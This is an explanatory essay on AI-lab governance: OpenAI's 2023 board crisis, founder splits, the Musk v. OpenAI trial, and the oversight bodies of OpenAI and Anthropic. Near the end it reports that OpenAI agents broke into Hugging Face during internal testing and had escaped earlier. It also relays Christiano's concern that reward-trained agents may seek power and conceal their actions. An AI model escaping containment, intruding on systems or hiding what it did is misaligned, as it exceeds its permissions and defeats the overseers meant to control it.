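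OpenAI's board had a duty to humanity, but it let Nadella, the head of the company's largest investor, help choose its successors. Nadella acknowledged at the trial that he had vetoed some candidates and approved others. He said he had suggested mostly general business leaders because "I didn't think the challenge was safety." Taylor pointed out that the outgoing directors formally appointed the new ones. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until late 2024, told the jury she had worried that the new directors lacked their predecessors' experience with AI safety.

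### What the outside review settled

The new board set up a special committee, which hired WilmerHale on 8 December, more than two weeks after Altman's return. The lawyers interviewed dozens of people and read the documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of their findings but not the report itself (OODA Loop, *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors*, 2024).

WilmerHale judged that the old board's statement of 17 November accurately described its decision and reasons, and Taylor added that the directors had acted in good faith. But the firm also found that they had acted hastily, without notifying important partners, completing a full inquiry or letting Altman answer their concerns. They had expected the dismissal to ease the company's internal problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise OpenAI. The firm concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

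The committee that commissioned the investigation had an interest in the result, since a finding that Altman had to leave would have embarrassed the board that had just kept him. Sutskever said he knew of no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers, but that he had been too removed from the investigation to judge it. Because the full report remains private, outsiders cannot check how the lawyers weighed the evidence. Toner and McCauley hinted at a different judgement in a joint statement in Techlife News' *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024), saying they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable".

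WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concern about safety. But Sutskever called Altman's conduct "not conducive to safe AGI", according to Republic World's *OpenAI Showdown*, and Luciano-Adams lists safety procedures among the reasons directors gave.

The accounts conflict less than they appear to. No witness described the dismissal as an attempt to halt a particular model, which is consistent with the review. But a chief executive who misstates whether a model needs a safety review damages both the board's trust in him and its ability to oversee safety. Whether Altman did this is still disputed, and the review's summary does not mention the GPT-4 Turbo episode.

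The new board also created an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors. This partly fixes the weakness that Sutskever's disappearing email exposed, because a director should not have to rely on two executives' private screenshots to learn what is happening.

### Why the legal right was not enough

The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal from real authority in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). In their model, a superior has the right to choose among projects, but studying them takes effort. If she has studied them, she picks the one she prefers. If only her subordinate has studied them, and his interests overlap enough with hers, she does best to approve his recommendation, because a blind choice could be disastrous. He then has real authority, even though she could overrule him at any time.

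Suppose a board can judge 20 percent of decisions for itself, and managers understand 90 percent. The board then effectively decides 20 percent of the time, and the managers decide 72 percent (90 percent of the remaining 80). In the last 8 percent, nobody knows enough to act. A board that wants more real authority has to investigate more, as OpenAI's directors did in the autumn of 2023 with help from Sutskever and Murati.

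This model does not explain why the directors then failed. They had decided to dismiss Altman and announced it, but they could not sustain the decision because nearly all the company's employees were able to leave.

Each employee's choice depended on what she expected her colleagues to do. Suppose, using invented numbers, that leaving is always worth 60, while staying is worth 100 if everyone stays and one point less for every 1 percent of staff who leave. If half leave, staying is worth only 50, so she does better to leave too. The same is true whenever she expects more than 40 percent to go. Everyone staying and everyone leaving are therefore both stable outcomes once people expect them. A rumour or a letter can move the company from one to the other by changing those expectations, even if nobody's opinion of Altman changes.

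Microsoft's offer mattered because it raised the value of leaving. If employees had needed to find new jobs separately, with leaving worth only 20, each would have had reason to leave only if she expected more than 80 percent of her colleagues to go too. With an offer worth 60, the threshold falls to 40 percent. Toner gave much the same account in court, saying that Microsoft's involvement "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats" and gave Altman more leverage to demand his job back.

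*Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Nadella denied demanding Altman's reinstatement but acknowledged offering up to $29 billion to bring him and others to Microsoft, which would average about $38 million per employee across the whole staff. Nadella said he made the job offers because employees were already planning to leave and he did not want recruiters to hire them away one by one. Toner's account does not contradict this, since the offers could have been a response to the employees' threat to leave and also strengthened it.

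The letter helped the staff coordinate because employees could count how many others had threatened to leave instead of guessing. An employee also gave up much less by signing than by resigning, since she would keep her job, her colleagues and the chance to sell her shares if the board gave in. The 97 percent figure therefore does not measure how many people admired Altman or how many would have moved to Microsoft. The directors could have learned how many would leave only by refusing the letter's demands, and they could not have reversed the departures if the threat had proved real.

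### A bad decision, bad handling or a bad design

On the most favourable reading, the dismissal was a mistake that the staff corrected. The memo relied heavily on second-hand reports, the directors never heard Altman's side, and WilmerHale did not think his conduct required removal. *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that Altman told the jury he returned at the board's invitation because he cared about the mission and the people. If this account is complete, the second premise is much weaker, because a board that corrects an error has not lost its power, and employees who object to a bad decision are a useful check.

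The board rehired Altman before any outside lawyer had examined the case, so the merits of the dismissal cannot have decided his return. WilmerHale's later finding that his conduct did not require dismissal also supports him less than his supporters claim, because directors may properly dismiss a chief executive even when they are not obliged to. The directors who have testified explain the reversal by its likely consequences. Toner said that Microsoft's offer "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the mission, and Sutskever wanted to save the company. Neither said that Altman had turned out to be honest. Even if the dismissal was wrong, the same pressure would have reversed a justified dismissal just as effectively.

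There is more evidence that the directors handled a defensible decision badly. Sutskever himself called the process rushed and blamed inexperience. Nadella said he could get no clear explanation from the directors and called the affair "amateur city". The company had three chief executives in five days before returning to the first, and the approach to Anthropic suggests that the board had no lasting successor ready. All these faults affected the staff's decision about whether to leave. A respected successor would have made staying more attractive, and a convincing account of the reasons might have led employees to expect fewer colleagues to go. An early understanding with Microsoft could have prevented the rival offer.

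If bad handling explains the outcome, the second premise is true of these directors but says less about boards in general.

The board could have published examples of the conduct it objected to when it announced its decision, since it no longer needed secrecy to protect the vote, although the examples might have exposed Murati as the source. Consulting Microsoft or the staff beforehand would have been riskier, because anyone consulted could have warned Altman, and Sutskever feared that a warning would be enough to stop the process. A thorough inquiry would have carried the same risk. A chief executive who is popular with investors and employees is therefore hard to remove carefully, and a board that acts in secret to avoid that difficulty will look amateurish afterwards.

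In a 2024 podcast clip that Musk's lawyer played to the jury, Altman said that the board had the legal ability to fire him but "in practice it didn't quite work", which he called a kind of governance failure. When OpenAI's lawyer questioned him later, he stressed that the outgoing board had fired him, rehired him and appointed its successors. Both statements are true, and the directors themselves took every formal step, including those that ended their own tenure.

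If the design was at fault, more skilful directors would have faced the same obstacle, so the second premise holds fully and supports the third, that the causes are general. OpenAI's non-profit controlled a company that depended on one investor for money and computing power, and on researchers whom any competitor would hire. Its charter gave the directors no leverage over the investor or the researchers.

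No board has attempted a well-prepared dismissal under the same structure, so the effects of bad handling and bad design cannot be fully separated. The best evidence against the design is that the board might have achieved little by holding out. Under its 2023 agreement with OpenAI, Microsoft had broad access to the company's technology and exclusive rights to commercialise it. Nadella testified that if OpenAI had imploded, the technology would not simply have disappeared, and added, "We have agency."

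If the directors had refused to yield, Altman and much of the staff could have carried on the same work at Microsoft. The board would have kept its legal authority over a company with few employees left. With better preparation, the board might have kept enough staff to avoid this, but it would still have had no power over those who left.

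## Founders who would not trust one another with control

OpenAI's directors had no power over employees who left, and some who left, before and after November 2023, founded laboratories that now compete with it. One explanation for these splits is that people who believe superintelligence will decide the future are reluctant to let anyone else control it, so they part ways and compete, and each new company makes it harder for the others to slow down. This would give the third premise the general cause it needs, but whether it fits these splits depends on what each founder demanded and what the others refused.

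### DeepMind's bid for independence

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 and sold it to Google in 2014. In May 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that DeepMind's leaders had negotiated for years for an independent legal structure, and that one idea was to use a structure found in non-profits. They reasoned that a single corporation should not control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Google ended the talks without agreeing to the change. In 2023 it merged DeepMind with its other large AI group, Google Brain, and put Hassabis in charge of the combined laboratory. Suleyman had already left Google, and later took over AI at Microsoft.

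Google had enough reason to refuse Hassabis even if it trusted him, because it owned DeepMind, paid for the research and wanted to use the results. Distrust better explains the founders' side, since they did not trust Google with what they were making.

Other people did not trust Hassabis. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind 'AI Dictatorship' revealed in emails from 2016* quotes Elon Musk as writing that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its philosophy was "one mind to rule the world". By then Musk and Altman had started a competitor.

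### A laboratory to beat Google

Sam Altman proposed what became OpenAI to Elon Musk in a May 2015 email, which Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces from the court record. Altman wrote that humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" under Y Combinator, the start-up investor he then ran. A non-profit would hold the technology for the world, and the researchers would earn what a successful start-up pays.

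In a November 2015 email, Altman told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent to release any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity, and that the researchers' contracts would refer to this rule. The board would consist of Altman, Musk, Sutskever and two outsiders whom the board would elect. The email appears in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, a collection of documents that OpenAI (2024) published during the lawsuit. Brockman hoped to enter the field as a "neutral group" and to get people to talk about humanity winning instead of any one company, according to a passage quoted in *OpenAI Email Archives*.

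Anyone could use Altman's reasoning from May 2015. If nobody can stop the technology, then anyone who thinks they are more trustworthy than the current leader has a reason to start a laboratory. The next person who distrusts that founder has the same reason, so the argument sets no limit on the number of laboratories.

### The negotiations of 2017

Donations were enough to fund OpenAI for its first two years, but its researchers then concluded that progress depended on the size of the experiments they could run. In July 2017 Sutskever wrote that OpenAI needed to grow from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 as soon as possible, and guessed that AGI would take less than $10 billion of hardware. Brockman sketched a path in which the non-profit would give way to a for-profit company in 2018 and later to a government project. Beside the government project he wrote "when: ??". In August an OpenAI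 program beat the best human players at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2, and Musk told the others that the win should trigger the next step.

The four men in the talks, Musk, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, all accepted that a for-profit company was needed, but they spent about six weeks failing to agree on who would control it. OpenAI says that Musk demanded majority equity, absolute control and the post of chief executive. OpenAI is a litigant, but some of the underlying messages support its account. Shivon Zilis, a go-between, reported on 4 September that Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about owning between 50 and 60 percent. On 15 September Musk registered a public benefit corporation to be the new company. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) notes that Altman also wanted to be chief executive.

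On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman emailed Musk and Altman under the subject line "Honest Thoughts". They told Musk that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said that he did not want such control, but they had seen during the negotiation how much it mattered to him, and they expected him to keep it once the company neared success. They wrote that OpenAI's purpose was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", whether Hassabis's or anyone else's, so it made no sense to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose.

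They were about as critical of Altman. They did not understand why the CEO title mattered so much to him, since his stated reasons kept changing, and they asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* treats these questions as early signs of the doubts that led to his dismissal six years later. But in the same email, they credited Altman with holding firm against Musk on long-term control when they had been ready to drop the issue. They blamed themselves for that and admitted that the prospect of financial returns within two or three years had been driving their decisions.

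Musk had told Sutskever and Brockman that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed because they thought the company would matter much more than any individual once it was on track to AGI. The events of 2023 suggest that both sides were partly right. Sutskever could not have changed OpenAI's course by leaving alone, but a threat by more than 700 people to leave together forced the board to reverse itself.

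Musk answered the same day that he had had enough. He said the others could either do something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a non-profit, and that he would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay. Altman replied the next morning that he was still enthusiastic about the non-profit structure.

In January 2018 Musk said that OpenAI was on a path to certain failure unless it merged into Tesla, his car company. The other founders also refused this, and he left the board in February. He may have dismissed safety concerns as he left. Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging* recounts a story from the trial that when a young safety researcher warned him at a staff meeting that a race to AGI could be unsafe, Musk called him a "jackass". In December 2018 he told OpenAI's leaders to raise billions of dollars a year immediately or forget it.

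In March 2019 OpenAI announced a capped-profit company controlled by its non-profit. This arrangement gave no founder a controlling stake, so it solved the problem raised in the 2017 email. It also made OpenAI dependent on outside capital, which weakened the board in 2023.

### The founders of Anthropic leave

Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's vice-president of research, left at the end of 2020, and in 2021 he and several former colleagues founded Anthropic. Sutskever testified that Amodei had once wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. This suggests a struggle over control, although Sutskever was one of the people who objected to those terms. Amodei described the split more mildly in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, saying that it is very unproductive to argue with someone else's vision and better to leave with people you trust and pursue your own vision.

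Anthropic's founders could have gone into universities, government or an organisation that only studied safety. Instead they built a company that trains frontier models, because they believed a careful laboratory had to be at the frontier to influence it. They also tried to guard against their own temptations through the trust that can appoint most of Anthropic's directors. Their departure left OpenAI with a strong competitor run by people who knew its methods, and fear of that competitor reportedly helped speed up ChatGPT's release. OpenAI also lost some of the employees most likely to have supported a cautious board in 2023. Nobody can know how they would have acted, but the board needed at least some of the staff to stay and would have had a better chance with them there.

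### The later ventures

Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and it has since merged into SpaceX, a for-profit company that he controls. In 2025 he also led investors in a failed $97 billion bid for the OpenAI non-profit's assets. Local News Matters counts both facts among the ironies of the trial, because Musk told the court that a non-profit was the right home for such a dangerous technology.

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and a month later co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which said it would sell nothing until it had built safe superintelligence. This plan removes the pressure to launch products, but investors will still eventually want a return. Murati left in September 2024 and founded Thinking Machines Lab, which makes AI models and tools. According to press reports on its 2025 fundraising, her vote on the company's board outweighs the other directors' votes combined. If so, Murati,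 who described as a witness the trouble one chief executive caused at OpenAI, is now a chief executive whose board cannot outvote her.

Neither Sutskever nor Murati had asked OpenAI for control of a company. Sutskever had tried and failed to remove Altman, and Murati had supplied the evidence for their accusations against him. From then until they left, they either worked under Altman or no longer worked with him at all.

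### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024, and later Microsoft. Two main claims went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. The first was breach of charitable trust. Money given for a particular charitable purpose may not be used for another, and Musk said he gave roughly $38 million in the early years for a non-profit that would develop AI safely and openly. The second claim, unjust enrichment, was that Altman and Brockman had grown rich at the charity's expense. Musk accused Microsoft of helping them.

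Musk wanted as much as $134 billion paid to OpenAI's non-profit, the removal of Altman and Brockman, and the reversal of the 2025 conversion that made OpenAI's business a public benefit corporation, according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026). His lawyer, Steven Molo, argued that the non-profit controlled the company in name only. He said it had hired employees just a month before the trial and mostly gave out grants. OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, replied that no document or witness showed any restriction on Musk's gifts, and that Musk had discussed a for-profit company before he left.

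Brockman's private journal was the most awkward document for OpenAI. In November 2017, two months after Altman's cheerful message about the non-profit, Brockman wrote that they could not credibly claim to be committed to a non-profit if they were going to turn it into a benefit corporation a few months later. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers cited the entry in January 2026 when she allowed the case to go to trial, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*. Brockman also wrote about how he might get to a billion dollars, and he told the court that his stake in OpenAI is now worth about $30 billion.

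The journal helps Musk's case, but it records what Brockman was thinking, not what he had promised. The 2017 emails help OpenAI more. Musk had registered a for-profit company for OpenAI, so he cannot have believed that it must never have one. But he wanted that company under his own control, which doesn't mean he agreed to one under someone else's, and his last offer in September 2017 was to carry on as a non-profit.

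On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, so the judge could have decided otherwise, but she adopted its finding the same day and dismissed the claims. For each claim, the jury had to decide whether the alleged harm came before a cut-off date. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives dates ranging from August 2021 to August 2022. Musk testified that he understood what had happened only in 2022, when Microsoft was preparing to invest $10 billion. OpenAI's lawyers pointed out that its for-profit subsidiary and Microsoft's first billion had been public knowledge since 2019.

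A court can reject a claim as too late without deciding whether it is true. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) reports that the verdict form shows the jurors answered only the questions about timing. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* adds that they did not reach OpenAI's own accusation that Musk had "unclean hands" because he tried to hire away its staff for a rival business. Even OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, acknowledged that the verdict did not settle whether his clients had stayed true to the mission. Neither the verdict nor the lawsuit therefore establishes whether OpenAI kept its promises.

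A ruling on the merits would have settled whether OpenAI had to use Musk's donations for a particular purpose, but not whether the company was building AI safely. Gonzalez Rogers kept the word "extinction" out of the expert testimony. The jury also never had to consider whether a donor may bring such a case. Under the usual legal view, the state enforces a charity's purpose, and California's attorney general had declined to join Musk. OpenAI's charter describes a duty to humanity, which cannot sue, and the plaintiff in this case was a competitor who filed years late.

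Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the judge thought an appeal would be difficult, because the date the time limit ran out is a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's answer. An appeal also faces a procedural obstacle, because the trial covered only three of Musk's dozens of claims. Molo said he would ask the court to let an appeal proceed before it had dealt with the rest. In late July, International Business Times still described this appeal as something Musk had vowed to file. It reported that xAI was already appealing in a separate lawsuit, which alleges that OpenAI stole trade secrets about data centres and which a lower court had dismissed twice.

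### "They only trust themselves"

In November 2026 the Indian podcaster Raj Shamani asked Altman why so many of the people who started the current wave of AI had gone their separate ways, and named Murati, Sutskever, Amodei and Musk. Altman did not name anyone but said, according to Infobae's Spanish-language report, that many people come to trust only themselves to build this technology because so much is at stake. Shamani asked whether they objected to the method or feared that someone else would have the power. Altman thought the two went together, in that people who think someone else's approach is bad conclude that he must not be allowed to have the power.

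This fits Musk well. In 2017 he would accept a non-profit or a company he controlled, but not a company that someone else ran, and he now has a company he controls. It fits Sutskever and Brockman badly, at least in that year, because they offered to give up equity and personal control and to make themselves easy to fire. They asked for a structure in which nobody could become a dictator. DeepMind's leaders also asked for a structure, but theirs would have given them more independence. Amodei falls in between. Altman fits about as well as Musk does, since he founded OpenAI because he did not want Google to build advanced AI first.

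His account is also convenient for him. Five witnesses at the trial described him as dishonest, according to The Next Web, and people who left after working with him for years may simply have concluded that he could not be trusted. If so, a different chief executive might have kept Sutskever and Murati. But distrust of Altman cannot explain every split, because Musk's break with the others was mainly about Musk, and the dispute between DeepMind and Google did not involve Altman. The fear of being second to the wrong person is therefore probably one cause of the splits, along with money, ambition and the quarrels that founders have in every industry.

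### Are several laboratories safer than one?

Altman does not regard the splits as a failure. He told Shamani that the world is much better off with several competing AI efforts that take somewhat different approaches. AP reports that at the trial he said one reason for founding OpenAI was the belief that no individual, however well-meaning, should have sole control of AGI. In August he called control by a single company or government "very, very bad", according to News Anyway's *Sam Altman warns against AI power concentration, but leads a closed-model giant* (2026).

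The argument for competition is a good one when the danger is a leader with bad intentions. Everything depends on who runs a company if it has the only superintelligence. If it has four rivals with systems of similar strength, they can expose it, defend themselves against it or offer its customers an alternative. Competition has already denied Musk and Google the sole control that others feared they would have.

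Dividing control among rival laboratories works less well against mistakes. As an invented example, suppose a planned system is too dangerous to build, and each laboratory's leaders have an 80 percent chance of seeing this and stopping. With one laboratory, the chance that nobody builds the system is 80 percent. With five laboratories judging independently, it falls to 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent, because one misjudgement is enough for the system to be built. Nick Bostrom and two fellow philosophers named this problem the unilateralist's curse in 2016. Real laboratories do not judge independently, since they read the same research and hire one another's staff. If all five always reached the same verdict, the chance would stay at 80 percent. But laboratories whose founders left because they disagreed about the right approach are unlikely to agree every time.

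Competition also makes it harder for leaders who judge correctly to act on their judgment. Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff in 2023 made their threat to leave more credible. Any well-funded new laboratory can make a similar offer, so a board that orders a halt in 2026 risks losing staff to more companies than Microsoft. Having other places to work also lets employees leave a reckless employer, as Anthropic's founders believed they were doing. Which effect is larger depends on whether researchers are more likely to leave a company for going too fast or for stopping, and in November 2023 OpenAI's staff preferred to keep the company going.

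Rival laboratories may not be able to check one another's power for long, either. They can do so only while they remain roughly level. If AI systems speed up AI research, a small lead could become a large one, and a single laboratory could become dominant without anyone having chosen that outcome. In October 2026 Altman told employees about three proposals that the industry had discussed for developing AI safely. In one of them, according to the headline of The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*, a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs", the chips its competitors depend on.

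Publishing models openly would spread power more reliably, because anyone with enough computers could run them. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI signed a letter asking the United States government not to restrict open models, although it keeps its own most capable models closed. But nobody can recall a model once its files are public. In July the Beijing company Moonshot AI released all of Kimi K3, one of the largest open models so far, and no agreement among the former colleagues from OpenAI would have prevented that.

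Those former colleagues can agree when they want to. International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* reports that on 12 September 2026 Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and that Altman and Musk both supported him within hours. Amodei promised that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work in its offices, but said that going further would require coordination across the industry. A long halt would put a laboratory far behind its competitors, whereas admitting evaluators would not.

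Altman's argument therefore supports having several laboratories, but not letting each one decide when to stop. Other industries have competition without leaving that decision to each company. Airlines compete for passengers, but when American regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, every airline in the country had to stop flying it at once, so none lost customers to a competitor that was still flying it. OpenAI's founders proposed something similar in 2023, an international authority over all the leading projects. This would move the decision to stop from people who don't trust one another to a public body, which would need the power to enforce it on all of them.

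## The boards, trusts and committees now in place

Until a public body can stop a frontier laboratory, the authority to do so lies mostly inside the laboratory. OpenAI has rebuilt its governance since its board's defeat in November 2023, and Anthropic revised its arrangements before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. OpenAI's old board relied on two executives for evidence and had no effective response when staff were ready to leave. The new designs mostly add legal rights, which the old board already had, and do less to give overseers better information or the means to enforce their decisions.

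### OpenAI's Foundation

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation and removed the cap on investors' returns. The non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation and held about 26 percent of the company, a stake that KPBS (2025) put at $130 billion. By the end of the year the foundation's shares were worth about $140 billion, and it had rights to another $27 billion in shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

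The Foundation controls the company through a special class of shares, Class N, rather than through this stake. Only the holder of the Class N shares appoints the company's directors, and it can also remove them. The Foundation could sell most of its other shares and keep this power, and only its own board can decide to give up the Class N shares.

But the stake gives the Foundation a financial interest in the company it oversees. If a halt cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, the Foundation would lose about $14 billion on its shares, more than 300 times what it gave in grants in 2025.

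The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charitable assets, agreed not to oppose the restructuring in return for commitments. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records those made to California. The most important commitment is that the commercial company's directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security. This is much stricter than the ordinary duty of a public benefit corporation's directors.

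The memorandum also gives the state some ways to monitor the company and the Foundation. Senior people from the company must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter. The Foundation must give 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission or the loss of its right to appoint directors, and the attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to study the proposal. He has no veto over these changes, so he would have to use his ordinary powers over charities, and would have those 21 days to decide whether to do so. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

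Not For Private Gain, a campaign by lawyers and AI-safety advocates, had fought OpenAI's restructuring for most of a year. Its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the result contrary to the company's charitable mission but "a substantial improvement" on the first proposal. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in non-profit law, agrees that the final structure is better. She told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that earlier plans would have left the non-profit handing out grants with little meaningful control over the business.

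The design's clearest weakness is that nearly all the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Bret Taylor chairs both. In July 2026, as OpenAI considered selling shares to the public, the chief executives of two banks, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, joined both boards (Dina, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, 2026). Both banks are prominent enough customers that OpenAI profiles them on its website, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). To use its strongest power, the Foundation's board would have to remove most of its own members from the company's board. "It's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits," Aprill said of directors in this position.

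The memorandum's remedy is annual training for these directors on the separate duties they owe to each board. Outside lawyers and the company's own chief compliance officer provide the training.

### The committee that can halt a release

The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation. Under the memorandum, it can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, including by halting a model's release, even when the company's own thresholds would allow the release. A contract between the Foundation and the company gives the committee a right of approval over actions related to safety and security. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, does not sit on the company's board, but he may attend all its meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

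The committee can therefore give orders about releases, but its authority over training and internal testing is less clear. It oversees both the development and the release of OpenAI's models, but the memorandum expressly lets it halt only releases, and OpenAI had not published the contract by September 2026. The difference matters because a model can do harm before release, as when OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during internal testing in July 2026.

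The committee may not be using its rights to information. The company must supply the Foundation with staff, research and models free of charge whenever the Foundation reasonably needs them, and the Foundation's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable. A committee with these rights could have its own engineers inside the laboratory. But Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation employed anyone to oversee the company, although it had hired people to make grants. The campaigners also couldn't find out whether the company had told the committee about earlier escapes by its agents before the July attack. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the non-profit is a grantmaking organisation.

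The best evidence that the committee's orders take effect is Kolter's own testimony in *Musk v. Altman*. He said the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and that its questions had held up a release many other times. He also said nobody had pushed back. OpenAI has not said which models these were or what worried the committee.

At OpenAI, chief executive Sam Altman or someone he designates ordinarily decides whether a model is safe enough to release. Under the company's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group first assesses the model's risks and recommends safeguards. That decision stands unless the board committee steps in. To do so, its part-time directors must notice a problem that Altman's staff have missed or accepted.

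In September 2026 the framework still dated from April 2025, and it did not mention the committee's power to halt a release. Not For Private Gain also points to a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May 2026 to comply with California's SB 53 and a European code of practice. OpenAI faces penalties under SB 53 if it breaks this second framework, but the framework is less strict than the older, voluntary one. It applies mainly to models that outsiders can use, and it says only that OpenAI "may" seek outside input where the older one provides for outside testing.

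### Paul Christiano's appointment

In September 2026 Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and its safety committee. He had led research at OpenAI on making language models follow human intentions before leaving in 2021. He also attends meetings of the company's board as a non-voting observer.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) explained that he was joining because he saw a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He put the risk at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three, but stressed that these numbers expressed a subjective belief and did not come from a model. They imply that he expects the annual risk to rise, averaging about 6 percent in the second and third years.

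He argues that AI systems may soon be able to do all the work of AI research, perhaps within months and perhaps only after several years. Each improvement would then produce more and better automated researchers, and six months of this might bring more algorithmic progress than the past decade. He believes the result would be superintelligence. Developers train their AI agents to obtain as much reward as they can, which could lead an agent to seek power and hide what it has done. He expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if anyone builds it without better ways to prevent such behavior.

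He did not think OpenAI or its competitors were on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he thought OpenAI could reduce the risk considerably if it "rises to the occasion", including by slowing down where necessary. He added that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of the company's safety practices.

Christiano improves the committee's ability to judge what it learns, because few people know the technical problem better. His appointment also brings the number of directors who serve only on the Foundation's board to two, which satisfies the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), which called for two within a year. California's memorandum differs slightly in that it specifies one "current" director besides Kolter, which on a strict reading means someone who was already on the board in October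 2025.

He asked the world to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". His committee doesn't publish its decisions, so outsiders can't yet judge it that way.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but that legal form does not make directors answer to the public, so the company added the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes how the trust could elect only a few directors at first and how that number rose over time.

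The trust has seats for five trustees, who serve one-year terms and elect their successors. They hold no shares in Anthropic and do not work for it. Neil Shah, who works in global health, chairs it. Ben Bernanke, who led the Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis, joined in July 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), and Chris Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, followed in October (Kahn, 2026). Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He also noted that the founders had helped to choose the first trustees, which might protect the mission or make the trustees less independent.

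Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. According to its prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, the seven founders own a company called Founder LLC, which holds a single share carrying 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters. A majority of the founders directs that vote, so any four of them can outvote all other shareholders combined, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Their share of the vote does not shrink if they sell stock or the company issues more, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*.

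The trust also holds a single share, which has no economic value and elects a majority of the board. Most press reports put this at four of seven directors. But the fourth seat has a condition attached, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a summary of an Associated Press article:

| Seats | Who fills them | Who else must agree |
|---|---|---|
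| Three | The trust | Nobody |
| Three | Shareholders, with Founder LLC casting 50.1 percent of the votes | Nobody |
| One | The trust nominates | The board's nominating committee, to appoint or remove the director |

Anthropic's founders are expected to control its nominating committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to choose nominees, but it exempts companies where a single holder controls the board. Anthropic qualifies because the trust elects a majority of its directors. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, on the committee. The trust's power to elect a majority therefore gives a founder a say in choosing the director who might break a tie.

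The trust has not always filled its seats. Jay Kreps, a director it had elected, resigned in May 2026, and the trust had not replaced him by 7 October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. For more than four months, the board had three directors from the trust and three chosen by other shareholders, so the trust did not have the majority it was meant to control. Under the company's rules at the time, the chief executive broke ties.

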